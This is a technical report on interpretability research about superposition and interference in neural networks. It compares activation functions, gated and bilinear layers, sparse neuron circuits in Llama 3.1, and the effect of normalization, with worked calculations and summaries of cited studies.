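Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has Dᵢ = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has Dᵢ = ½. Scaling all vectors by the same factor doesn't change Dᵢ, so Dᵢ avoids the problem with D*.

This quantity still measures only geometry, and Shi and colleagues point out that it specifies neither a decoder nor an accuracy. For instance, 200 random directions in 20 dimensions have an average Dᵢ of about 0.09, so an untrained model would seem to represent about eleven features per dimension. An average can also hide which features a model has dropped. For the ReLU toy model, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which some features overlap and the model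 drops others.

Features can overlap without being recovered well even when every feature is always present. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension, in a model without a bias. At low sparsity, both weights can settle near 0.71, so the model stores the sum of the features and outputs half of it for each. The features overlap completely, and the model can't recover them separately. An experimenter who looked only at WᵀW could mistake this for superposition.

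### When both features are worth storing

Comparing errors instead of overlaps leads to a different conclusion about the smooth functions. With one dimension and two equally important features, a model can store one feature and ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions. The figures below assume that feature strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the features are so rare they almost never occur together, and that each option uses its best vector length. They are calculated from the functions' formulas, not measured in trained models.

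| Function at the output | Error when storing both, as a share of the error when storing one |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% |
| GELU | 13% |
| SiLU | 28% |
| Tanh | 99% |
| Linear | 100% |

The order matches what the cutoff view predicts, and tanh again behaves almost like a linear function. But with GELU and SiLU, storing both features is still far better than storing one, and for GELU this holds even if one feature is only 6% as important as the other. These results don't explain why Lad and Kostolansky found so many GELU models with a single stored feature at high sparsity.

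Training may have stopped short of the best solution. Suppose a GELU model has given the whole dimension to the more important feature. If training adds a little of the other feature, the interference is all close to zero, where GELU halves both positive and negative values and so filters out almost nothing. When the second feature is less than about 43% as important as the first, this interference raises the error more than representing the second feature lowers it, so training doesn't add that feature. Storing both features fully would still give a lower error, because more of the interference would be negative enough for GELU to suppress. ReLU doesn't create this barrier, since it removes negative interference of any size.

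A comparison of activation functions needs several random starts for each setting, because with only one run we can't tell whether a result comes from the activation function or from where training happened to stop. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models for every point in their chart of two features in one dimension, dropped the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. For five features in two dimensions, they had to repeat the training and keep the best result to get clean solutions. Lad and Kostolansky describe no repeated runs, and neither do the later replications.

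An activation function without a cutoff can also support a superposed solution. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyses toy models that apply f(t) = t³ or another odd power at the output, with no bias and with features that are negative as often as positive. It compares the best possible model's error with the error from always outputting zero. For a linear model, or one without overlaps, the reduction in error is at most proportional to p·m, where p is the probability that a feature is present and m is the number of dimensions. With the cube, the reduction is proportional to p·m³, provided there are more than m³ features and p is no larger than about 1/m³. For ten dimensions, these conditions require more than a thousand features, each present in at most about one in a thousand inputs.

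The cube works because it shrinks small readings much more than large ones. One can choose m³ directions so that no two overlap by more than about 1/√m. If one feature is active with strength 1, a linear readout gives false readings on all the others, and their squares add up to about m². Cubing reduces each false reading to about 1/m^1.5, so the squares add up to only about 1. Tanh instead compresses large readings and passes small ones almost unchanged.

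This gain in the number of features comes with lower accuracy on each one. If strengths are normally distributed, the best cubic readout has an R² of only 0.6, even for a feature with its own dimension. The theorem also doesn't cover training, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner think gradient descent is unlikely to find such highly structured arrangements.

### From ReLU to a linear function

Replacing ReLU with GELU changes several properties of the activation function at once. Replacing it with a leaky ReLU changes only the treatment of negative inputs, which are multiplied by a slope α instead of set to zero. The function is ReLU when α = 0 and linear when α = 1. In the toy models of *Controlling Superposition*, an online write-up, superposition decreased gradually as α increased.

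In theory, the best vectors for the two rare, equally important features in one dimension still point in opposite directions at every slope α below 1, but their squared length is 1/(1 + α²), so they get shorter as the slope rises.

| Slope α | Squared length of each vector | Error when storing both, as a share of the error when storing one | D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 40% | 0.63 |
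| 0.8 | 0.61 | 78% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 1.00 |

Both features share the model's single dimension throughout, so Dᵢ stays at ½, even though D* rises from ½ to 1 as if they were moving into separate dimensions. The accuracy with which the model recovers them does change. We would therefore expect a gradual decline in superposition if each increase in slope lets more interference through, but the size of the weights alone can't show whether features have separated.

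*Controlling Superposition* also tests InceptionV1, an image classifier pretrained with ReLU. Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU in one block at a time, without retraining, reduced accuracy most for blocks 3a and 4e and least for the last block. With a larger slope for negative inputs in block 4e, the predictions collapsed onto a few classes, and the classifier labelled 1,093 of 4,096 images as "buckle". *Controlling Superposition* treats a large drop in accuracy as a sign that the block relies on superposition.

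However, a trained network can depend on its ReLU for reasons other than filtering out interference. In the write-up, changing the slope after training also disrupted a small network that had learned to tell points in a ball from points in a shell around it, a task that requires the ReLU to form a curved boundary. The fall in accuracy therefore measures how much a block needs its nonlinearity, whatever the purpose.

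Models trained with the new slope from the start adapted much better. Autoencoders for images of handwritten digits reached about the same reconstruction error whether the middle layer had a ReLU, a leaky ReLU or no nonlinearity. Only the middle layer's function changed, so the layers around it may have compensated. The view that superposition moves elsewhere would predict this, but the experiment didn't track where the features were.

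### Superposition without a nonlinearity

The comparisons so far that measure overlap in trained toy models all use independent features, except for some of the leaky ones. With correlated features, even a linear model can make use of overlapping directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) compares two autoencoders, one with a ReLU at the output and one without, trained on 12 features whose correlations form a circle, as those between the months of the year might. The linear model arranged the feature directions in a circle. The ReLU model did the same when it had few dimensions, but with six or more it arranged them in opposite pairs.

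If the correlations confine the inputs to m dimensions, a linear autoencoder with m hidden dimensions can reconstruct them without interference on inactive features. This probably explains a puzzling result in *Controlling Superposition*. Some of its toy models had five features, three colours and two shapes, and each training input combined one colour with one shape. With two hidden dimensions, the training loss rose as the activation function became more linear, but with three it hardly changed. Any two of the colour values determine the third, and one shape value determines the other. The inputs therefore vary in only three dimensions, and a linear model with a bias and three hidden dimensions can reconstruct them perfectly.

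Changing the loss has a larger effect. In another informal experiment, a linear model had to store 100 independent features in two dimensions. Each training input had one target feature with a strength between 0 and 1, and any other feature could also be present with a strength of at most 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target, not false readings on the other features. Even when each of the other features was present 95% of the time in training, the model learned to give the highest output to the correct feature for 31 of the 100 features when they occurred alone. When the other features were always absent in training, that number was easily above 50.

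The linear model does not filter interference here, because the loss no longer penalizes it. Suppose the 100 directions have equal length and are evenly spaced around a circle. If one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours each read 0.998. The squared false readings add up to 49, so under the usual loss this arrangement would do much worse than always outputting zero, which gives a total squared error of 1. Critics objected that ignoring inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy, since later layers in a real network have to read features with little interference.

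When only one feature is active, a suitable nonlinear decoder can still recover any number of features from two dimensions, because the hidden vector's direction identifies the active feature and its length gives the feature's strength. The experiment shows that the encoder doesn't need an activation function to store features in superposition. A nonlinear step can come later, such as picking the largest output. Whether the original toy model needs its ReLU therefore depends on what the loss trains it to recover.

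### A fair comparison

An activation function at the output can still influence how the hidden layer stores features. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), autoencoders had no activation function before the layer under study, but that layer's representations clustered around separate directions when the network used anisotropic functions, which, like ReLU, treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions. The results suggest that superposition with such distinct directions may not arise with isotropic functions, which treat all directions alike. This supports the idea that the activation function matters, but anisotropic and isotropic functions differ much more than ReLU and GELU do.

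To compare functions of the latter kind fairly, one would have to let each work at a scale that suits it, which the standard toy model doesn't allow. One could fix this by adding four learned numbers, shared by all features, to the readout:

x′ = c·f(k·WᵀWx + kb₀ + b) + d

Here k sets the sharpness, c and d set the output range, and b₀ shifts all pre-activations together. This readout can produce exactly the same outputs with sigmoid as with tanh, so any difference between them must come from training. GELU and SiLU can come as close to ReLU as desired when k is large, so their lowest possible error is no higher than ReLU's. If GELU models learned a large k and then recovered as many features as ReLU models, the earlier differences came mostly from scale. If they kept a small k and recovered fewer features, the shape of the cutoff affects the solution reached in training.

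The main result should be the number of features the model recovers. Shi and colleagues propose two suitable measures. The packing degree is the largest number of overlapping features per dimension that a given kind of decoder can recover to a given accuracy, such as an R² of at least 0.9. The superposition benefit is the difference in error between the best model without overlaps and the model under test, at the same width and with the same kind of decoder. A random matrix would score badly on both with the toy model's readout, and longer vectors alone wouldn't improve either.

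The comparison would need to train models with each activation function from dozens of random starts and report the lowest loss and the spread of losses at each sparsity level. It would also help to freeze the encoder of a trained GELU model and fit a new ReLU readout to it, and to do the reverse. If the ReLU readout recovered more features than the original readout, the GELU model had stored features that its own readout couldn't recover well. The experimenters should then repeat the comparison with correlated features.

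Even this would test only the readout of stored features. In the toy models, SoLU makes the reconstructed features compete, whereas in a language model it makes hidden neurons compete and is usually followed by a LayerNorm. Testing competition between hidden neurons requires putting the activation function on the hidden layer and using a task that needs it, such as computing absolute values, with and without the LayerNorm.

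## Do gated linear units filter interference or multiply it?

In a gated layer, each neuron multiplies two readings of the incoming vector, a gate and a value, and both can contain interference. Multiplying them can shrink or enlarge the error, depending mostly on whether the feature is present.

### What a product does to errors

Suppose the correct readings are g for the gate and u for the value, and interference adds e₁ to the gate and e₂ to the value. Without an activation function, the neuron outputs

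(g + e₁)(u + e₂) = gu + ge₂ + ue₁ + e₁e₂

The figures below, up to the discussion of bilinear layers, are this report's own calculations from this formula and the SiLU formula, not measurements of trained networks.

In the simplest case, the gate and the value read the same feature. If the feature is absent, g and u are zero and the output is e₁e₂. If it is present with strength 1, the output is 1 + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂, so the two errors add up. SwiGLU's correct output for a present feature is 0.73 instead of 1, so the last column gives its output as a fraction of 0.73.

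| Errors on gate and value | Absent feature, plain product | Absent feature, SwiGLU | Present feature, plain product | Present feature, SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.21 | 124% |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | −0.01 | −0.005 | 0.99 | 102% |
| −0.1 and 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.005 | 0.99 | 96% |
| −0.1 and −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.81 | 79% |

With an input error of 0.1, a single ReLU neuron without a bias outputs 0.1 when the feature is absent and 1.1 instead of 1 when it is present. SwiGLU makes the false reading for the absent feature about 20 times smaller than ReLU does, but raises the error on the present feature from 10% to 24%.

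The same reduction applies to weak real features, so a feature with a strength of 0.1 also comes out as 0.01 or 0.005. Like SoLU, a product suppresses small values whether or not they are interference.

Gating protects much less against interference when the gate and the value read different features, as in a neuron that detects a combination of two. Suppose the value's feature is present with strength 5, the gate's feature is absent, and both errors are 0.1. The correct product is zero, but the plain product is 0.1 × 5.1 = 0.51. This is a tenth of the neuron's output when both features are present, so the interference is as large relative to the signal as with ReLU.

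### Correlated errors

The gate and the value are computed from the same vector, so their errors are often related. The next table gives the root-mean-square error of the output when both errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1.

| Neuron | Absent feature | Present feature |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| Product, errors always equal | 0.017 | 0.20 |
| Product, errors independent | 0.010 | 0.14 |
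| Product, errors always opposite | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Correlation also determines whether the errors drift. When a feature is absent, the average output of the product is the covariance of e₁ and e₂, which is zero if the errors are independent and 0.01 if they are equal. The average for ReLU is 0.04, so at this level of interference the drift that Zhou describes for ReLU would be weaker in a product and could be absent.

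A network can't always make the two errors opposite, although opposite errors look ideal. If both projections read the feature with strength 1, so does the average of their two directions. The interference on this average readout is (e₁ + e₂)/2, which typically can't be smaller than the interference on the best linear readout. For small errors, the product's error on a present feature is about e₁ + e₂, so it is at least about twice that of the best linear readout, whatever the two directions are. The last row of the table therefore requires a linear readout that already has no interference to filter.

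### Negative gates

A plain product of gate and value has no cutoff. In the earlier arrangement of three directions at 120 degrees, each absent feature has a reading of −0.5. If the gate and the value are both −0.5, their product is +0.25, a false reading of 25%. Larger weights don't help, because they scale the signal and the false reading by the same factor.

SwiGLU's gate does better because SiLU approaches zero for large negative inputs. In the same example, its false reading is 13% of the signal, and multiplying the gate's weights by 10 reduces this to 0.2%. A ReLU gate would remove the false reading completely. But when the gate's input is moderately negative, SiLU passes up to 28% of the value with its sign reversed.

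The sigmoid gate of the original GLU can also limit errors on present features, because it levels off at 1. For example, the gate could be σ(10(r − ½)), where r is its reading of the feature. If r and the value are both 0.1 too high, an absent feature gives an output of 0.002 and a present one comes out 10% too high, with nearly all of that error coming from the value. A SiLU gate can't limit errors this way because it keeps growing with its input.

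### Bilinear layers

A gated layer without an activation function is called a bilinear layer:

B(h) = (Gh) ⊗ (Uh)

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued that such layers are much easier to analyse than ordinary ones. If h is a sum of features with strengths xⱼ and directions wⱼ, a neuron with gate direction g and value direction u outputs

Σⱼ Σₖ xⱼxₖ(g·wⱼ)(u·wₖ)

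In a bilinear layer, each contribution to the output comes from a pair of features and has a fixed weight that doesn't depend on which other features are present. Ten active features form 55 such pairs, counting each feature paired with itself. If the feature directions are known, one could therefore list every unwanted interference term from the layer's weights. A ReLU layer's output can't be divided into pairs this way, because whether a neuron is on depends on all the features together.

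Sharkey also proposed a way to control superposition. If training keeps the gate's readings small and a bias adds 1 to each, the gate stays close to 1 and the layer is nearly linear. By the formula above, an absent feature then outputs e₂(1 + e₁), which is almost the full interference on the value. Tightening or loosening the limit on the gate would show how much of a network's performance depends on superposition, but Sharkey leaves that experiment to others. It would need a way to separate the limit's effect on superposition from its effect on useful nonlinear computation, which the limit also restricts.

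Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, turned the idea into a method. For any chosen direction in the layer's output, they combine the weights into one symmetric matrix Q, so that the output in that direction is hᵀQh. They then split Q into eigenvectors, directions vᵢ at right angles to one another, each with a weight λᵢ called an eigenvalue:

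hᵀQh = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·h)²

This describes exactly what the layer does in that direction, and finding it requires no input data. Overlaps with an eigenvector are squared, so small ones matter little, but a large negative overlap counts as much as an equally large positive one.

In classifiers of handwritten digits, most eigenvalues were close to zero, and the main eigenvectors for each digit looked like its strokes. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The main eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

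Pearce and colleagues studied a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after an MLP layer. One output feature was active on words such as "not" and "never" when a negative word like "bad" would otherwise have been likely, and it made positive words more likely. Its matrix had two eigenvalues that stood out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66.

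Two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign are what a simple product of two readings produces. If g and u have length one and are at right angles, then

(g·h)(u·h) = ½(p·h)² − ½(q·h)²

where p = (g + u)/√2 and q = (g − u)/√2. When only one of the two features is present, both squares are equal and cancel. So in this circuit a sentiment feature without a negation has little effect, although nothing sets its contribution to zero. A bilinear layer can remove unwanted output by cancellation instead of a cutoff.

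The two eigenvectors reproduced the feature's activation only partly, with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where it was active. In larger models with 12 and 16 layers, trained on web text, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues report that correlations were generally lower for inactive features, which they describe as dominated by noise. Because the larger models' figures exclude inputs where the feature was absent, they don't show that a bilinear layer filters interference well on those inputs. The sparse autoencoder that reads the layer's output also has its own cutoff, which keeps only the 30 largest features.

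The eigenvectors needn't be monosemantic. A matrix's eigenvectors are always at right angles to each other, unlike features in superposition, so a matrix that combines many overlapping features can have eigenvectors that match none of them. The method also needs meaningful output directions to start from. In deep models these come from sparse autoencoders, which have to be trained on data.

### How much does the gate's activation function matter?

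If models relied heavily on SiLU's cutoff to remove interference, they should perform noticeably worse without the cutoff. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on TinyStories with three kinds of gate.

| Gate | Loss after equal data | Loss after equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| none (bilinear) | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReLU | 1.332 | 1.337 |
| SiLU | 1.321 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but the bilinear layer was faster to compute. The ReLU gate did worse than the SiLU gate here, which doesn't support the view that a sharper cutoff is better.

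*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) reports even smaller differences in four-layer TinyStories models. Gates with ReLU, GELU, SiLU or no activation function all ended with losses between 1.902 and 1.907. On handwritten digits, the bilinear layer had about twice SwiGLU's loss (0.143 against 0.073), but both classified 97.8% of the images correctly.

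Abohwo and Mosen also proposed a gate that keeps the sign of its input and compresses large values. It did slightly better than the others on TinyStories, at 1.902, and its main eigenvectors resembled those of a bilinear layer. But the eigenvectors no longer describe the layer exactly. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a layer with a nonlinear gate can't be rewritten as the table of pairwise weights that makes bilinear layers easy to analyse.

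According to the same survey, a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch because deployed models use other gates. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the eigenvector method, instead suggests converting existing models by fine-tuning. Pearce and colleagues tried this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They replaced SiLU with x·σ(βx), which equals SiLU at β = 1 and x/2 at β = 0. They lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained on another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same amount of further training with SiLU, and the gap was still shrinking.

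So a trained model can lose most of the benefit of its gate's cutoff with only a modest drop in performance, if it can adjust its weights. This agrees with the calculation for small interference, where most of the filtering comes from the product. The result doesn't show that interference stayed the same, since the model could have rearranged its features or learned to make interference cancel.

Bilinear layers also allow researchers to compare models without choosing test inputs. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) calculate from the weights how similar two such networks would be on normally distributed random inputs. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on ordinary pictures missed the change, but their measure detected it. The measure is the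 same whether a mechanism is in one neuron or spread over many, so it avoids the problem of polysemantic neurons.

Because random inputs weight all directions equally, the measure also counts connections between features that rarely occur together in real data. This is a drawback for studying interference, since two language models could appear dissimilar even if they differ mainly in harmless interference weights, like the one from "IN" to "utions".

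### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, went further and removed the activation function from a layer that uses only a few neurons at a time. For each token, a small gating network gives every neuron a score and keeps the eight highest. The output is

Σ gᵢ(vᵢ·h)rᵢ, summed over the eight selected neurons

where gᵢ is the neuron's score, vᵢ its input direction and rᵢ its output direction. Several such groups, called channels, run in parallel and their outputs are added. To avoid scoring every neuron separately, the gating network calculates two short lists of scores and identifies each neuron by a pair of entries, one from each list. A million neurons then need two lists of a thousand.

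The layer handles interference through both selection and multiplication. Any neuron outside the top eight contributes exactly zero. This resembles the competition in SoLU, but with a fixed number of winners. The layer multiplies each selected neuron's score by its reading, so errors in the two add up, as in other products. If fewer than eight neurons are relevant, the layer still selects eight, and interference can determine which ones fill the remaining places. These consequences follow from the design, but Schug didn't measure interference.

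Adding an activation function to the selected neurons made predictions worse. All the models in this test had 1.2 billion parameters and used the study's largest compute budget.

| Activation function on the neurons | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| none | 18.19 |
| Swish (SiLU) | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

Using no activation function beat the other three options by 0.13 to 0.15 nats, a far larger gap than in the comparisons of gates above. Schug concludes that selecting neurons already makes the layer nonlinear enough. This explains why the layer can do without an activation function, but not why adding one hurts. One possible reason is that ReLU sets every selected neuron with a negative reading to zero. This may be a useful filter in a layer of thousands of neurons, but with eight it could waste half of them. The order of the results fits this explanation, because the functions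 that pass more of the negative readings did better.

Schug also compared the new layer with an ordinary GELU layer, SwiGLU and two mixture-of-experts designs at four compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, using the model size that best suited each design. The new layer had competitive perplexity at every budget, and the paper reports an overall improvement. However, each token used less than 0.1% of the feedforward parameters in the largest of these models, so the layer could have many more parameters than a dense one for the same compute. It may also be slower in practice than the operation count suggests, because current hardware runs dense calculations more efficiently.

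The interpretability tests used a separate four-layer model trained on TinyStories. The selected neurons and their scores determine which linear map the layer applies to a token, so Schug treated them as the token's circuit and compared circuits by the angle between their score vectors. Names formed one cluster, with pronouns nearby, and different punctuation marks formed others. Of the ten circuits closest to that of one occurrence of "dog", four came from other occurrences of "dog" and five from other animals, such as "kitten" and "mouse". Even the closest circuits to that of "wore" were far away, and their tokens had no apparent connection with it.

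To test whether the circuits mattered, Schug took sentences such as "The turtle was slow" and replaced the scores for one noun with those for another. This moved the prediction only moderately towards the other noun's adjective, and replacing them at the noun worked better than at the last word before the adjective.

The tests show that similar inputs tend to use similar groups of neurons, but not that individual neurons are monosemantic or that feature directions overlap less. An ordinary MLP layer might also produce similar activations for "dog" and "kitten", and the tests on TinyStories don't include one for comparison.

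### Sparse circuits in gated models

Deployed gated models provide more direct evidence about neurons. Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SwiGLU, and repeated the main comparison on two Gemma 2 models. They treat the MLP layer's entries as neurons, taken after the layer multiplies the gate and value but before the next matrix mixes them.

The main task was subject-verb agreement. The model's input is, for instance, "The parents" or "The parent", and the score is how strongly its output favors the verb that agrees with the subject. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this score, using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, and tested the highest-ranked neurons on 40 other pairs.

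Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference remains after fixing every neuron outside the chosen set at its average value. Completeness measures how much remains after fixing the chosen neurons instead. A perfect set scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

About 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both, counting the same neuron at two word positions as two. The whole model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. Sets chosen from the MLP layer's output, after the neurons' activations are mixed, had to be about 100 times larger to do as well. This suggests that the neuron axes are special in gated layers too, although it doesn't separate the effect of the SiLU from that of the multiplication.

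The comparison with sparse autoencoders depends on how the neurons are ranked. With Integrated Gradients, a standard method, the sets of neurons had to be somewhat larger than the sets of autoencoder features. The gap closed with RelP, a method that fixes the sigmoid inside SiLU at its output for the given input, which makes a SwiGLU layer bilinear for the ranking. Each hidden neuron then depends on the input twice, through the gate and through the value, so adding up the effects of all inputs would give twice the correct total. The researchers therefore halve the effects that pass through the product. Because of the same double dependence, a 10% error in both the gate and value readings becomes a 21% error in their product.

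In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For a question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Some related to Texas and others to naming a capital. Turning down the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

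### Do sparse circuits count against superposition?

If each feature were spread evenly over a large part of a layer, 200 neurons couldn't control a model's choice of verb almost completely. These results count against that form of superposition, but features can be in superposition without being spread that widely.

If a layer has 5,000 neurons and 50,000 features, and each feature uses 20 neurons, then each neuron is shared by an average of 200 features. A researcher could still control any one feature through just its 20 neurons.

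The tests also remove much of the interference. Fixing the other neurons at their averages stops them from varying with unrelated features, and the paired sentences differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. To find out what else the 200 neurons do, one could fix them while the model does unrelated tasks and measure how much worse it performs, or count how many separate circuits each neuron belongs to.

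Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models pack in more features without making their activations less sparse. The models would then have both more superposition and small circuits, as in the example. The researchers can't confirm this, because Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 both have gated layers and the study has no ungated model for comparison. In the small transformers of Smithline and Mascioli, gated neurons were harder to interpret than ordinary ones, and a shortage of neurons did not explain the difference.

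### The missing comparisons

None of these studies measures interference in gated and ungated language models of equal size. Shazeer's tests kept the number of parameters equal but compared only performance. The TinyStories experiments compare different gates but have no ungated baseline. Schug's comparison includes an ungated baseline but holds compute equal instead of size.

"Equal size" could mean the same number of parameters or the same number of neurons. A model with vectors of 4,096 dimensions might have 16,384 neurons in each ordinary MLP layer, while a gated layer with the same number of parameters has about 10,900. If the gated layer's neurons were more polysemantic, the cause could be the multiplication or the smaller number of neurons. A fair test would need one gated model with the same number of parameters as the ordinary model and another with the same number of neurons, each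 trained on the same data from several random starts.

A toy model would be the easiest place to start, because its features are known. Its hidden layer would compute something that needs a nonlinearity, such as absolute values or whether two features are both present. Experimenters could then add interference of a known size to the layer's input and measure the error separately for present features, absent features and pairs with only one feature present. By the calculation above, a gated layer should do well on absent features and poorly on present ones, but training might produce weights that avoid part of the problem.

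In existing models, researchers could check how strongly errors in the gate correlate with errors in the value. That requires estimates of the feature directions, which sparse autoencoders provide only approximately. It would be simpler to repeat the subject-verb test on an ungated model such as GPT-2 and a gated one of similar size. If both needed about 200 neurons, gating probably wouldn't explain the small circuits in Llama.

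## Does normalization before a layer suppress interference or pass it on?

In Llama and similar models, RMSNorm rescales the vector before it reaches a gated layer. Rescaling can't separate a feature from its interference, because it multiplies both by the same number. It can still change what the next layer does with them, since a bias or a smooth activation function affects large and small values differently.

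### A fixed threshold on a rescaled vector

Suppose that all feature directions have length one, that every pair has a dot product of 0.1, and that four features are active with strength 1. The dot product of the resulting vector with an active feature's direction is 1.3, with 1 from the feature itself and 0.1 from each of the other three. For an inactive feature it is 0.4. The vector's squared length is 4 + 12 × 0.1 = 5.2, so normalization divides both readings by 2.28, giving 0.57 and 0.18. (RMSNorm scales a vector to length √m, where m is its dimension, rather than to length one, but the next layer's weights can absorb that constant.) This example and the ones that follow are calculated from the definitions, not measured in trained networks.

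The false reading is 31% of the true one both before and after the division. If a ReLU neuron then subtracts 0.2 from each reading, the outputs without normalization are 1.1 and 0.2, so some interference survives. With normalization, the outputs are 0.37 and 0. The threshold removes the false reading, but it also removes 35% of the active feature's reading, compared with 15% without normalization.

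The benefit is clearer when the number of active features varies:

| Active features | Active and silent reading, before | Active and silent reading, after | Silent as a share of active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.10 | 10% |
| 4 | 1.3 and 0.4 | 0.57 and 0.18 | 31% |
| 16 | 2.5 and 1.6 | 0.40 and 0.25 | 64% |
| 100 | 10.9 and 10 | 0.33 and 0.30 | 92% |

Before normalization the false reading grows without limit. After it, the false reading never exceeds 0.32, so a single fixed bias could block it on every input, although little of the signal would be left on crowded ones. For a neuron with weights w and threshold b,

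ReLU(w·h/|h| − b) = ReLU(w·h − b|h|)/|h|

Normalization therefore turns a fixed threshold into one that rises with the length of the incoming vector.

Overlaps in a real network would have mixed signs. If an inactive feature's direction is random in m dimensions, dividing the activation vector by its length gives that feature a reading with a standard deviation of exactly 1/√m, however many features are active. In 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, and a threshold three times as large lets through about one false reading in 700. Without normalization, the spread of false readings grows roughly with the square root of the number of active features, so a threshold that suits ten features is too low for a hundred. But normalization also shrinks each active feature's reading as more features become active. With 100 nearly perpendicular active features of equal strength, each reads about 0.1, and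 subtracting the threshold removes almost half of that.

Division can also make interference worse. If the only feature present has a strength of 0.05, the interference on an inactive feature is 0.005 before normalization and 0.1 after it. A threshold of 0.02 would remove the interference before normalization but let most of it through afterward.

These effects require a bias. Without one, ReLU(w·h/|h|) equals ReLU(w·h)/|h|, so normalization doesn't change the balance of signal and interference. The SwiGLU layer defined earlier has no biases, and RMSNorm has no shift parameter either, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. A model could build a threshold from a feature that is always present, but normalization would divide that threshold by the same factor as everything else, so the neuron would filter as if there were no normalization. In such a layer, rescaling affects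 how well a neuron filters only because SiLU is curved.

Some trained models seem to use thresholds. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) studied the Pythia language models, whose early layers have to recognize a huge number of word combinations. In one model, three neurons responded to "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data. An idealized model of this scheme predicts large input weights and large negative biases, and the early layers had both to a much greater degree than later ones. The study didn't test what normalization contributes.

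### Sharpness of the gate

The length of the normalized vector also sets how sharply GELU and SiLU cut off, because both behave more like ReLU when pre-activations are larger. In the example with four active features, the readings after subtracting 0.2 are 0.37 and −0.025. At that scale, the leak is 5% of the signal for GELU and 6% for SiLU. RMSNorm in 4,096 dimensions makes the vector 64 times longer. If the bias grows by the same factor, the leaks fall to 0.4% and 1.1%. Training can also adjust this scale through the normalization layer's learned gain.

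### What mean subtraction adds

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the part of the vector that lies along u, the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The overlap between two features changes from wᵢ·wⱼ to

wᵢ·wⱼ − (wᵢ·u)(wⱼ·u)

If the overlaps of 0.1 in the example came entirely from a shared component along u, subtracting the mean would remove all the interference. But if two features had components of 0.3 and −0.3 along u, subtracting the mean would raise their overlap from 0.1 to 0.19.

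Subtracting the mean is a linear step, so a weight matrix could do it too. Heimersheim (2024) explains in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias can be folded into neighbouring layers, which leaves only the division. Mean subtraction affects the division only by removing anything along u from the denominator, so it can't weaken other features there.

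### Features that weaken each other through the denominator

Normalization can make two features affect each other even if they don't overlap. Suppose feature A has strength 1 and reads 1 alone. Adding a feature B at right angles to it, with strength 3, makes the vector √10 long. Normalization divides by that length, so A's reading falls to 0.32. If the next layer subtracts a threshold of 0.2, A's output drops from 0.8 to 0.12.

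This isn't interference in the sense used so far, because A still reads zero when it is absent, even if B is present. But a low reading of A can result from either a weak A or a large value in the rest of the vector, and the next layer can't separate these cases using that reading alone.

B can also make the cutoff less sharp for other features. With three directions at 120 degrees and pre-activations of 10, −5 and −5, SiLU's leak was 0.3%. Adding B outside their plane shrinks the pre-activations to 3.2, −1.6 and −1.6 and raises the leak to 9%. If a gated neuron's gate and value both read the active feature, both shrink, so the neuron's output falls to about a tenth.

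The effect of normalization on interference depends on the length of the vector being normalized. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) states that if a normalizer ignores the scale of its input, its derivative is inversely proportional to that scale. Doubling the length of the residual stream therefore halves the effect of adding a given small vector. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) applies similar reasoning to depth. If L layers each add an independent vector of length one, the stream grows to a length of about √L, and a later layer has to write a vector about that long to have much influence. By the same arithmetic, after 64 such additions, later layers read a feature that one layer wrote at strength 1 at a strength of about one eighth, unless other layers have reinforced it.

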